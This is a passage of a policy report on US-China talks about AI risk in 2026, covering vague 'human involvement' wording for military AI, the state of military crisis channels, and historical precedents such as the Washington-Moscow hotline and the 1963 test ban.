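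Trump and Xi had a second opportunity that day, when they also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen and issued a joint declaration with him. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University had suggested in May that China and the United States extend their nuclear understanding to other nuclear powers, including Russia. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that the three men promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, without giving a date. AI is not among the points the article lists.

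### What "major" and "involved" leave undefined

Bessent described the military agreement in three ways in one interview. He said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved.

The differences between Bessent's versions would have mattered a great deal in Iran. Under the first, a person would have had to take part in every decision AI made, even small ones such as which drone to send back for fuel. The second leaves minor actions to the machine. Under the last, software could have picked every target on the first day, because people ordered the war and so a human was involved in launching the operation.

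"Major" could refer to the size of the force, the number of people at risk, the kind of target or the consequences. These measures conflict, since one small drone could sink a warship and start a war, and a cyber agent could shut down a power grid without anyone firing a shot. Defensive systems pose a different problem. A ship under missile attack may have only seconds to respond, so requiring a person to approve each interception could get the crew killed. If each military sets its own threshold, it can choose one that requires no change to its existing plans.

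The word "involved" is just as loose. It could describe an officer who approves each target, one who watches a screen and can press a stop button, or one who wrote the instructions a week earlier. The time the officer has also matters. At the pace of the first day in Iran, a single officer reviewing more than 1,000 targets without a break would have had at most 86 seconds for each. Ten officers dividing the targets could have spent about 14 minutes on each. A human would be involved in both cases, but only the second gives the reviewer much chance of noticing that a building is a school.

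Human control requires more than human involvement, because the person must also be able to stop the system. Xi's phrase is closer to that standard, but it covers all AI and includes no instructions for commanders. Bessent's wording applies to military operations but uses the weaker verb. An agreement that combined the Chinese wording on control with the American focus on military operations would be stronger than either government's account.

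### Did the November dialogue meet?

As of December 6, 2026, there is no public confirmation that the dialogue held a separate session in November, and no public list of participants. On November 24, five days after the Shenzhen summit, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next session as set for that month. Neither the Chinese readout nor Bessent's reported interview describes the summit as the promised exchange, though the two governments could count it that way, since Bessent went there after saying that it would advance the dialogue. A conversation between presidents would be a poor substitute for technical staff comparing how they test models.

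The state of the incident channel is equally unclear. Two days before Shenzhen, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. They may have appointed people in private, but without names, a test or a starting date, outsiders have no reason to assume that anyone would answer.

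### How long each step took

| Subject | From proposal to first meeting | From first meeting to agreed text | From agreed text to working mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk talks under Biden | At least 6 months, to Geneva | No general text on AI risk | None |
| Human control of nuclear use | Unclear; public US request on May 2, 2024 | 6 months if Geneva covered it, otherwise less | None after two years |
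| AI dialogue under Trump | 18 weeks from the Beijing summit to New York | 5 days | Separate session unconfirmed after 10 weeks |
| Incident channel | Unknown; the first offer was private | 5 days, if New York was the first discussion | No public sign of staff after 10 weeks |
| Military AI in general | Unknown | No matching text 17 days after Shenzhen | None |

The wait for the first session of the Trump dialogue was eighteen weeks by the more favorable count. It was almost eleven months if counted from October 2025, when China raised the subject but did not make a specific offer.

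The United States and China took six months to get from a first meeting to an agreed text in 2024, but only five days in 2026. This was partly because the September 2026 text committed them to less. It promised talks and a channel for messages, while the 2024 Lima sentence concerned how a government may decide to use nuclear weapons. The officials in New York in 2026 were also preparing for a summit that began four days later, whereas the delegations that met in Geneva in 2024 had no presidential meeting until November.

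This suggests that presidents' meetings can replace a crisis as a source of deadlines. The two presidents met three times between May and November 2026 and expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. But summits encourage announcements, and both governments can announce a channel before deciding who will answer it. The last stage depends on officials continuing the work after the summit, and none of these projects has publicly completed it.

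### What prompted the revival in 2026?

On the American side, the most obvious answer is the alarm over Mythos that Gewirtz described. Within weeks of the model's release, AI was on the agenda in Beijing. Singer wrote on the eve of the summit that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that Bessent had warned of large-scale AI attacks on American banks. American officials were still concerned in the autumn, when, according to Reuters, they wanted to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks and floated asking laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information.

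Mythos also got attention in China, where the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy think tank in Beijing, cited it in a May 13 essay as an example of fast-growing risks. But Zhao and Fu had called for cooperation months before Mythos was released, which is further evidence that Beijing's interest predated the model.

People on each side have also explained the other's interest in talks as a sign of weakness. According to Lawder, Bessent said in May that China wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead. In July, Asia Times described Chinese commentators who thought Washington had asked for talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining an advantage, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries. Both explanations are self-serving, and neither involves a fear of imminent war.

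By the strict definition, the revival did not need a crisis. Cyberattacks, unlike the release of Mythos, do cause harm, and Bessent has said that attackers are using Chinese models, but neither government has described those attacks as bringing the two countries close to war. The earlier round is a less clear example, because Woodside came nine months after the spy balloon incident, which had badly damaged relations but had not made leaders fear war within days. Chinese officers seem to have last feared an American attack at the end of Trump's first term, more than five years before the Beijing summit.

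The fears that Mythos raised seem to have shaped the agenda. They concerned hackers, banks and commercial laboratories, and the two governments responded with a dialogue that finance and trade officials prepared. Military AI first appeared in the American account in Shenzhen, six months after the Beijing summit, and the Chinese government has not yet published the commitment that Bessent described.

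## Can the American and Chinese militaries reach each other quickly?

If an American drone lost its radio link and flew toward a Chinese destroyer, a warning would have to go through the armed forces, because the finance and trade officials who prepared the AI dialogue do not command ships or aircraft. The two militaries have been building channels for such messages since 1998, and they now meet regularly. But in most emergencies, Beijing has answered late or not at all.

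### The channels

| Channel | What it does | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Maritime consultations (1998) | Review encounters at sea and in the air | US Pacific commands and the PLA |
| Defense telephone link (agreed in 2008) | Connects defense leaders by phone, and since 2015 by video | Ministers and top officers |
| Notification memorandum (2014) | Each side tells the other about major military activities | The two defense ministries |
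| Encounter rules (2014) | Set out how crews should behave when they meet | Ship captains and pilots |
| Crisis communications working group (2020) | Plans how the two sides would communicate in a crisis | Pentagon civilians and PLA liaison officers |
| Theater commander calls (2024) | Connect the people who command forces in the region | US Indo-Pacific Command and the PLA's Southern Theater Command |

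The maritime consultations are the steadiest of these. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command hosted PLA representatives in Honolulu in November 2025, and officers from the US Pacific Fleet, Pacific Air Forces and the Coast Guard also attended (U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, 2025). The two sides met in Hawaii again in late May 2026, two weeks after Trump left Beijing, according to China Daily's *To show its sincerity for talks, US should rein in its allies* (2026). China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) reports that they met in Shanghai in November 2026 and exchanged ideas for 2027. The participants know how encounters go wrong, but they discuss those encounters months after they happen.

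The defense telephone link is for emergencies. American officials proposed it in the early 2000s and China agreed in February 2008, according to *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026). The rules are in an annex on crisis notification, which USC's US-China Institute has published. They refer to "proposed calls", so one side asks for a conversation and the other has to agree to it. Once a year, officials should count the calls and discuss the circumstances of every call either side proposed.

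That review belongs to the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, an annual meeting of policy officials. In December 2025 Alvaro Smith, a deputy assistant secretary, met Major General Ye Jiang there, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks*. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.)

Connecting theater commanders is useful because they can give orders to the forces that might collide. In September 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo of US Indo-Pacific Command spoke by video with General Wu Yanan, whose Southern Theater Command covers the South China Sea. The Eastern Theater Command, which is responsible for Taiwan, was not on the call. The Watch, a magazine published by US Northern Command, cites Politico's judgment that such contacts have not produced a reliable way to communicate in a crisis.

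The quickest contact is between crews, by radio. In 2016 a Chinese vessel seized an American underwater drone, the closest precedent here for an incident involving an uncrewed machine. The Chinese crew acknowledged American radio requests to return it, then ignored them. Freeman and McFarland found no sign that anyone used the telephone link.

### What happened when Washington called

On April 1, 2001, a US Navy surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island, where China held all 24 of them for 11 days. The US ambassador in Beijing, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who had commanded American forces in the Pacific. Even he waited 12 hours for the Chinese Foreign Ministry to answer his call. In 1999, after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, President Jiang Zemin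 refused for several days to speak to President Clinton, although the two countries had announced a presidential phone link in 1998.

In August 2022, after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, China canceled the theater commander talks, the maritime consultations and the Defense Policy Coordination Talks. It kept the telephone link, but during the visit neither Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin nor General Milley could reach his Chinese counterpart. The canceled policy talks were also where American officials were supposed to ask why a call had failed.

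Austin tried again in February 2023, after US forces shot down the Chinese balloon. Washington had understood the link to be for this kind of event, but Defense Minister Wei Fenghe refused the call. His ministry said that the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue.

Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts at Woodside in November 2023, but restoring them took most of a year. The two countries' top officers spoke in December, policy talks resumed in January 2024, and maritime consultations resumed in early April. Austin spoke to China's new defense minister, Dong Jun, on April 16 (Robertson, 2024, *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks*). The commanders' call followed in September, ten months after the summit.

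In November 2024, China's defense minister, Dong, declined to meet his American counterpart, Austin, even though Biden and Xi had reached their nuclear agreement in Lima three days earlier. Beijing blamed American policy toward Taiwan. Robertson (2024), in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*, called the refusal the first breakdown in a year.

The telephone link's one clear success came in the fall of 2020, when Milley used it to assure his Chinese counterpart that Trump was not about to manufacture a military crisis before the election. Retired officers and scholars had helped by relaying Chinese fears to the Pentagon through unofficial dialogue. The call shows that the line works, and that the Chinese system behind it works when China's leaders badly want to hear from the caller.

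China is more willing to set up channels than to use them. Freeman and McFarland note that it has often negotiated new ones after a bad period in relations. The talks that led to the presidential phone link followed the 1996 Taiwan Strait confrontation, by most accounts an acute crisis. The defense link agreement followed a year in which China destroyed a satellite with a missile and turned US warships away from Hong Kong ahead of a storm. Those events caused alarm and anger but little fear of imminent war. So the two militaries did not need a crisis to agree on a phone link, though reaching agreement took several years.

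### Why the phone goes unanswered

If the Pentagon asks for an urgent call about a runaway drone, the Chinese officer who receives the request can't decide whether the minister should take it, so he passes it upward. The military, the Foreign Ministry and the Party leadership must then agree, before anyone talks to the Americans, on what happened, what China wants and what the minister may say. Freeman and McFarland write that this may take days, because information and authority in the Chinese system mostly flow down from the top.

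The officer could pick up the phone anyway, but in a live conversation he might admit a fault, reveal where a ship is, or seem to accept the American version of events. Lower-level officials who deal directly with a foreign government also risk accusations of foreign influence. Nobody is likely to punish the officer for waiting, and a better telephone would not change these incentives.

The risk expert Christian Ruhl has suggested a text line that lets the recipient confirm receipt of a message without formally replying. Freeman and McFarland like the idea because a junior officer could confirm receipt without committing his government. For a drone warning, that confirmation might be most of what the sender needs.

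Lack of authority explains a delay of hours or days, but China's leadership chose to go without most of the regular military talks for fifteen months, from August 2022 to November 2023. Chinese strategists have written about crises as chances to show resolve and gain bargaining power, and a leader who thinks this way may prefer to leave the other side guessing. Beijing also says that hotlines distract from what it sees as the root problem, Washington's refusal to respect China's political system and core interests. American officials were complaining about this attitude well before the balloon. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, who coordinated White House policy on the Indo-Pacific, wanted Chinese leaders to "rethink their previous ambivalence" about crisis management, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2021).

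An AI accident might go better than these cases. In most of them, Washington was asking Beijing to explain itself, return something or accept an American account. A warning that an American drone had malfunctioned would give Beijing information it wanted, as Milley's call did. A warning about a malfunctioning Chinese drone looks much harder to get, because someone in the PLA would have to report the failure to superiors, who would then have to decide to tell the Americans before the drone arrived.

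### The unsigned memorandum

The latest attempt to improve communication began in Malaysia on November 1, 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dong. Hegseth announced that the two countries would set up military channels and said relations had "never been better", according to AP's *US and China agree to set up direct military communication channels*. The details were to follow at another meeting.

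Contacts increased over the next year. In July 2026 the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, hosted Ma Zhaoxu, China's executive vice foreign minister, at the Pentagon (Robson, 2026). Ma is a diplomat, so even this meeting was not between the two militaries. By September 20 the two sides were discussing better channels ahead of Xi's visit, according to sources cited in The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties* (2026).

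Their militaries then agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). ABC News said the Chinese statement gave few details. Neither side has published the memorandum's text, so outsiders can't tell whether it covers accidents involving AI.

The crisis working group met in Washington on November 2 and 3. Cynthia Carras, a Pentagon director for China, led the American side, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei led the Chinese, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). The two sides discussed "additional channels", which suggests that they had not settled everything in September. The Pentagon calls the meeting annual, but it was only the group's fourth since 2020. Wang, deputy director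 of a regional bureau in the PLA's office for international cooperation, can help design a channel and carry messages, but he does not command the forces it would have to reach.

In mid-November the *South China Morning Post*, citing unnamed sources, reported that disagreement inside the Trump administration was slowing the negotiations. The Russian magazine Profile summarized that report on November 15 in *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (2026), adding that both sides hoped for a deal before the Shenzhen summit. The report reverses the usual account, in which Washington asks for a channel and Beijing refuses. It is plausible, because in June *Can Trump sustain his detente with China?* (Seth, 2026) had already described resistance to Trump's warmer policy in Congress and within his administration. But the sources are anonymous, and officials in either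 country could gain by blaming the Americans for the delay.

No signing of the memorandum was announced at the November 19 summit. A week later, the Chinese Defense Ministry's spokesman, Chen Xi, opened its monthly briefing by announcing a seminar on managing international crises, but Xinhua's summary of the briefing does not mention the memorandum. As of November 26, 2026, there was no public report that the two militaries had signed it, two months after they agreed to do so and almost thirteen months after Hegseth's announcement.

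A visit could give the two militaries an occasion to talk. On November 13, reporters asked Chen whether Hegseth and the US Pacific commander would soon travel to China. Chen said the Chinese side "values strategic communication" but did not confirm either trip, according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026).

### What American law and politics allow

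Section 1201 of the US defense authorization act for fiscal year 2000 bars the defense secretary from authorizing any contact with China's military that would endanger national security through "inappropriate exposure" to any of twelve subjects. These include nuclear operations, surveillance and reconnaissance, joint combat operations, and experiments related to a transformation in warfare. The act exempts search and rescue and humanitarian work.

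The law does not mention AI, but military AI overlaps with several of the twelve subjects. The law prohibits only contacts that create a security risk, which leaves room for judgment, and the telephone link and the maritime consultations have both operated under it. Pentagon lawyers could probably approve a meeting about how to report a runaway drone. They would be much less likely to approve one about how Maven ranks its targets, although that is where a discussion of human control would become specific. Skeptical officials can also cite the law as a respectable reason to refuse a meeting.

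Sanctions have also hindered contact. The United States sanctioned General Li Shangfu in 2018 over purchases of Russian weapons. Li became defense minister in 2023, and Beijing cited the sanctions when it refused a meeting between him and U.S. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin in Singapore that June, although they did not legally prevent Austin from meeting him.

American officers also have reasons to hesitate. Milley's calls to China had helped calm a nuclear-armed rival, but after they became public in 2021, Trump, who now commands the US military, said Milley should be tried for treason if the reports were true. A general who remembers that might want written permission before calling Beijing, which would add to the delay on the American side.

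### An army that answers to the Party

The PLA is the army of the Chinese Communist Party. It takes orders from the Central Military Commission, a Party body that Xi chairs, not from the ministries that run the economy or foreign policy. The defense minister handles contacts with foreign militaries but does not command troops. Dong, the defense minister, was not a member of the commission when he and Hegseth agreed to set up channels in November 2025. Hegseth, by contrast, could pass on Trump's orders to American forces.

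Purges have made it harder to know whom to call. In 2024 the Party expelled Wei, who had refused Austin's call in 2023, and his successor, Li. In October 2025 it expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice chairman of the commission. In January 2026 the Defense Ministry announced investigations of another vice chairman, Zhang Youxia, and of Liu Zhenli, the chief of the Joint Staff Department. Liu had taken the December 2023 call that reopened contact between the countries' top officers. Trump had dismissed the American on that call, General Charles Q. Brown, in February 2025.

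*From Pandemic to Purges* (2026) records a sharp fall in overseas meetings by senior PLA officers in 2025. The purges may have contributed, though a count of meetings can't establish the cause. The purges did not stop routine contacts with the United States, since the policy talks, the maritime consultations and the crisis group all met between November 2025 and November 2026. They are more likely to cause problems in an emergency, when an American commander needs a Chinese officer who knows him and feels secure enough to act quickly.

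Few PLA officers can feel secure now. Chen said at the November 26 briefing that teams were touring the entire PLA to explain a new Party decision on stricter discipline. An officer who has just attended one of these sessions has good reason to check with his superiors before answering a foreigner.

### Can the Treasury warn the Pentagon?

Before the Beijing summit in May, Chinese analysts told Wang that Trump and Xi might discuss setting up channels to communicate about military AI risks. The leaders later assigned the AI dialogue to Bessent and He Lifeng and left military crises to a separate memorandum. Lawder and Chiacu reported that the Treasury secretary disclosed even the November understanding on military AI.

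Trump's choice of Bessent may have advantages beyond the convenience of the trade teams' regular meetings. He Lifeng belongs to the Politburo, the group of about two dozen people at the top of the Party, so a message to him might reach Xi sooner than one to a senior colonel. Section 1201 restricts the defense secretary, so the Treasury is free to talk as long as no Pentagon official meets the PLA in the process. This makes the arrangement easier, though there is no evidence that it was why Trump chose Bessent.

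A finance-led channel still can't bind either military, because Bessent has no authority over American commanders and He Lifeng has none over the PLA. Trump and Xi have that authority, so a promise they make about human control could take effect if each turned it into orders. In the United States that would normally mean a Pentagon directive, and in China it would mean an instruction from the Central Military Commission. Neither government has published such an order since Shenzhen.

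The channel could inform the armed forces only if someone passed its messages on. An American warning about a drone would go from the unit that lost it to the Pentagon, then to the Treasury, He's office, the commission and the Chinese fleet. A drone 20 kilometers from a ship and flying at 200 kilometers an hour would reach it in six minutes. In 2001, Prueher waited 12 hours, 120 times as long. The Pentagon might also hesitate to tell the Treasury about a drone on a secret mission, and even more to let the Treasury tell China.

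For slower problems, such as a cyber agent that spreads between networks over several days or a commercial model that leaks data, the finance officials may have enough time. They may also know the companies involved better than the generals do. But someone on the American side must have the job of connecting them to the military, and that kind of staff work has been weakening. In *Why the Trump-Xi relationship may be the weakest link in US-China ties* (Magnier, 2026), analysts said that shrinking institutional channels had left diplomacy too dependent on the two leaders' personal rapport. After the September summit, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing was more hopeful, and saw the new military dialogue and crisis mechanisms as an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". There is not much support for that view so far, because the memorandum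 is unsigned and the incident channel has no publicly named staff.

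## Did earlier rivals need a crisis before they opened security talks?

Rivals have opened security talks without a crisis, although a recent crisis usually sped them up. Of six well-known agreements between 1963 and 2015, two resulted directly from acute crises: the hotline between Washington and Moscow and the nuclear reductions of 1991. The other four grew out of concerns that built more slowly, though the agreement between India and Pakistan is a borderline case because of the fear of an attack.

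### The hotline

In October 1962, as John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev tried to avoid a nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, some of their exchanges took as long as seven hours, Time reported the next spring. Miller writes in *Nuclear Hotlines* (2020) that the crisis left "chastened leaders" on both sides who wanted to handle the next one better.

A hotline between Washington and Moscow was proposed years before the Cuban missile crisis. PNND, a network of legislators who work on nuclear disarmament, dates the first drafts of the proposal to 1954. Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin both promoted the idea before the crisis, and Gorkin pressed it on Kennedy, Richard Nixon and Khrushchev in person. Officials in both countries objected, according to 27 East's *High-Stakes Hotline*, and the plan stalled.

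Talks on a hotline moved quickly after the Cuban missile crisis. The United States formally proposed a direct line in December 1962, and the Soviet Union accepted on April 5, 1963. Four days later Charles Stelle and Semyon Tsarapkin, who represented the two countries at the Geneva disarmament conference, held their first private meeting on it, according to N.Z. Press Association's *U.S. Cool To U.K. “Hot Line” Interest*. On June 20 Stelle and Tsarapkin signed the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), which included an annex of rules for operating the link.

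The United States and the Soviet Union were mostly agreeing on equipment when they set up their hotline in 1963. Kennedy wanted a teletype because he thought heated words over a telephone might lead to war. *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* describes the transatlantic cable and radio circuit this required. The line opened on August 30, 71 days after the signing. By December 6, 2026, the American and Chinese AI incident channel had had 72 days to open, but it was still not known to work.

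Leaders did use the hotline. On June 8, 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, and President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the US aircraft heading for the ship were only going to investigate. Washington and Moscow added satellite circuits under a 1971 agreement. Miller notes in the 2021 version of the paper that other nuclear rivals have copied the hotline.

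The crisis caused this agreement in the sense that reluctant officials changed their minds after it. But they already had a design to work from. Without the earlier drafts and lobbying, Kennedy and Khrushchev would first have had to work out what they wanted.

### The reductions of 1991

Hard-line Soviet officials tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 and failed within three days. The Soviet state nearly fell apart afterwards. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Acted to Help Gorbachev Control A-Arms*, President George H. W. Bush and his advisers feared that some of an estimated 27,000 Soviet nuclear warheads would fall into the wrong hands, and thought that ordinary negotiations might take years.

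Bush therefore skipped them. On September 27 he announced that the United States would scrap its land-based short-range nuclear weapons and remove those on its ships, and he asked Gorbachev to do the same. Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. The two countries had needed nine years to negotiate START, the treaty on long-range weapons they had signed that July.

Corin describes the 1991 promises as only politically binding, with no means of verification. The United States finished withdrawing its weapons in 1992. American officials later said that Russia had not kept all of its promises, but outsiders can't tell whether they were right because the two sides hadn't agreed to any inspections. Bush evidently accepted the lack of verification in order to move quickly, because an unverified Soviet withdrawal was still better than leaving thousands of small warheads scattered across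 a collapsing country.

This crisis was acute but unusual. Washington feared that Moscow would lose control of its weapons, so the two presidents wanted the same thing. According to the National Security Archive (2016), Bush's offer also took up proposals that Gorbachev had made years earlier.

### The test ban

The Limited Test Ban Treaty came out of talks that began in 1958. American, British and Soviet negotiators opened the final round in Moscow on July 15, 1963, and agreed on July 25 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. People who cite the treaty as proof that rivals can move fast usually have only those ten days in mind.

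Radioactive fallout was the original worry. In 1954 an American test in the Pacific contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. The three nuclear powers carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents. President Dwight Eisenhower also cared about his country's reputation. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told his advisers in 1954.

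The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it would stop nuclear testing on its own, which put pressure on Washington to respond. Eisenhower, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed to let scientists first study how to detect tests. That summer in Geneva, experts from both sides compared methods including air samples, sound waves and seismic waves. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the air as small as one kiloton, and nine in ten underground explosions of five kilotons or more. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered a one-year pause in testing. Negotiations on a permanent ban opened on October 31, 1958.

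No acute crisis had prompted the talks. They then stalled over the technical problem of telling a small underground test from an earthquake. Washington wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, and Moscow at first wanted a veto over their visits. In January 1959 the Americans announced new data suggesting that many more earthquakes looked like tests than the Geneva experts had thought. Soviet negotiators suspected that the announcement was a diversion. The US Air Force had overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, but it classified its work so highly that nobody found the error for several years.

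Crises set the test-ban talks back. By the spring of 1960 the negotiators had narrowed their differences enough that leaders might have settled the rest at a summit in Paris. On May 1 Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, which ended that chance. In September 1961, during a confrontation over Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing, and the United States soon followed.

The Cuban missile crisis revived both sides' interest in a test ban. In December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would drop his absolute opposition to inspections, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. He offered two or three a year. The Americans had once asked for 20, but Kennedy was now willing to consider five. The two sides were perhaps two inspections apart and still failed to agree. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered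 that we were in a relatively weak position."

The Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* documents an April 1963 letter in which Kennedy and Macmillan offered to send senior representatives to Moscow. Khrushchev agreed to receive them. On July 2 he gave up on a complete ban and accepted one that excluded underground tests, as Washington had suggested in 1959, 1961 and 1962. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that excluding underground tests removed the need for inspections on Soviet soil, because each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests from outside. Soviet officials also tried to tie the treaty to a non-aggression pact between East and West, but the Western envoys politely kept to the test ban.

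The three governments signed the treaty on August 5, and none of them has tested in the atmosphere since. France and China refused to sign and carried out more than 70 atmospheric tests between them. The signatories moved their testing underground, so the treaty reduced fallout much more than it slowed the arms race.

The same leaders discussed both bans after the same crisis, but they settled the limited ban in ten days and never agreed on the complete one. Disagreement over inspection probably explains most of the difference, though the generals also gave up less under the limited ban. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted it on conditions that protected their testing program.

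### Incidents at sea

During the 1960s American and Soviet ships bumped each other, and their aircraft flew dangerously close. In March 1968 the United States proposed talks on keeping such encounters from escalating, according to the Federation of American Scientists. No single encounter had made leaders expect a war. The Cuban missile crisis had ended more than five years earlier, but the 1967 war in the Middle East, when Johnson used the hotline, was more recent and had frightened people in both capitals.

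The Soviet Union took 32 months to agree to talks. Nixon, who became president in 1969, may have persuaded Moscow that he was serious about arms control by pushing early for ratification of the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, according to a U.S. Naval Institute article. The first session took place in Moscow in October 1971, and the second in Washington the following May.

Naval officers ran the talks, and they needed only two sessions of nine days each. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, credits their practical approach and low political profile. US Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement at the Moscow summit on May 25, 1972. It requires crews to take steps to avoid collisions, stay out of the other side's formations, and keep a safe distance when watching its ships.

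The proposal took 50 months to become an agreement, but the negotiators met for only 18 days of that time. They could work quickly because both navies wanted to keep their sailors alive, and because a captain can see whether the other ship is keeping its distance.

The American and Russian navies stayed in contact after the Soviet Union collapsed. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, recalls that American and Russian delegations marked IncSea's fortieth anniversary together in 2012. By the fiftieth, Russia was at war in Ukraine, and he had heard of no similar celebration.

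### The cyber commitment of 2015

American and Chinese officials first met in a working group on cyber issues in July 2013, more than two years before Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised in September 2015 that their governments would not steal commercial secrets by hacking. China suspended the group in May 2014, after the US Justice Department indicted Chinese military officers for hacking American companies.

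The Carnegie Endowment notes that by August 2015 the US government was reportedly preparing sanctions on Chinese companies that had profited from stolen secrets. Xi was due in Washington the next month. *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*, from the Congressional Research Service, quotes Obama on September 16 calling the theft "an act of aggression that has to stop". Nine days later, with Xi beside him, Obama (2015) announced a common understanding. The Council on Foreign Relations judged that the sanctions threat "seemed to have worked".

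Nobody feared a war, so there was no crisis in the strict sense, but a credible threat and a fixed date put pressure on the two governments as a crisis might have. It also helped that the promise was easy to make. The EastWest Institute's *What Do the Obama-Xi Agreements Mean for Cyber?* noted at the time that the promise restated both governments' existing positions, that neither admitted to this kind of theft, and that compliance still needed work. *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*, by Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues, records that the two countries also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity. Ministers met to start that work on December 1, nearly ten weeks after the announcement.

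The evidence on compliance is mixed. In 2016 the security company FireEye reported that intrusions by groups it believed to be based in China had fallen sharply. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before Xi made the promise, so the indictments or changes inside China may explain more of the decline. In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign for China's Ministry of State Security, and American officials said the campaign broke the 2015 commitment. China denied the accusation. The promise may have reduced theft for a while, but it gave neither government a way to prove that the other had cheated.

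### India and Pakistan

On January 1, 2026, India and Pakistan exchanged lists of their nuclear sites for the 35th year in a row (Husain, 2026, *India and Pakistan Exchange Lists of Nuclear Assets*). They had fought each other only eight months earlier. They exchange the lists under a 1988 agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations.

The idea grew out of Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor in Iraq in June 1981, after which Pakistan began to fear that India would try the same thing. *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* (Mehmood, 2024) describes several years of rumors and threats. In 1983 Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist warned his Indian counterpart at a meeting in Vienna that Pakistan would answer any strike by hitting nuclear facilities in Mumbai. In 1984 Pakistan reportedly received intelligence of a joint Indian and Israeli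 plan to attack its site at Kahuta.

On December 17, 1985, Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi and President Zia-ul-Haq said publicly that they would not target each other's nuclear facilities. The 1984 scare, if it counts as an acute crisis, had passed about a year earlier. It is hard to say how close to war the two governments thought they were, so the case could support either answer.

Officials took three years to turn two sentences at a press conference into a treaty, holding three rounds of talks between 1986 and 1988. They disagreed mainly about a clause that would have required regular contact, which India suspected Pakistan would use to bring in inspections. Pakistan gave way. The Reagan administration encouraged both sides. In the winter of 1986–87, a huge Indian military exercise, Brasstacks, frightened Pakistan. Akhtar and Neog (2024), in *Through the Sands of Time*, think the exercise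 may have added momentum, but they note that serious work on the agreement had begun much earlier.

The foreign secretaries signed the text on December 31, 1988, while Gandhi was in Islamabad to meet Pakistan's new prime minister, Benazir Bhutto. Ratification took until January 1991, and the two countries exchanged the first lists on January 1, 1992.

The agreement has lasted partly because it reveals so little. Each government decides which sites to list. Using the 1999 lists, the only public ones, Mehmood calculated that the coordinates narrow a site's location only to a circle of up to about 113 square kilometers, roughly three-quarters the size of Washington, D.C. Lists this imprecise are nearly useless for targeting an airstrike, so militaries can share them without much worry.

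Critics call the exchange symbolic. Neither country has attacked the other's nuclear sites since 1988, but neither had done so before, and fear of retaliation would explain the restraint just as well. The agreement also failed to calm Pakistan in May 1998, when it was about to test nuclear weapons and suspected that an Indian and Israeli strike was coming. Its clearest benefit may be that it gave India a specific commitment to reaffirm at the time. Attempts to broaden the agreement have failed. India proposed in 1994 that it also cover cities and economic targets. Pakistan replied that India should then pull back troops, missiles and long-range aircraft, and India did not agree. When India tried again in October 1998, Pakistan refused for similar reasons.

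### A shock that led to nothing

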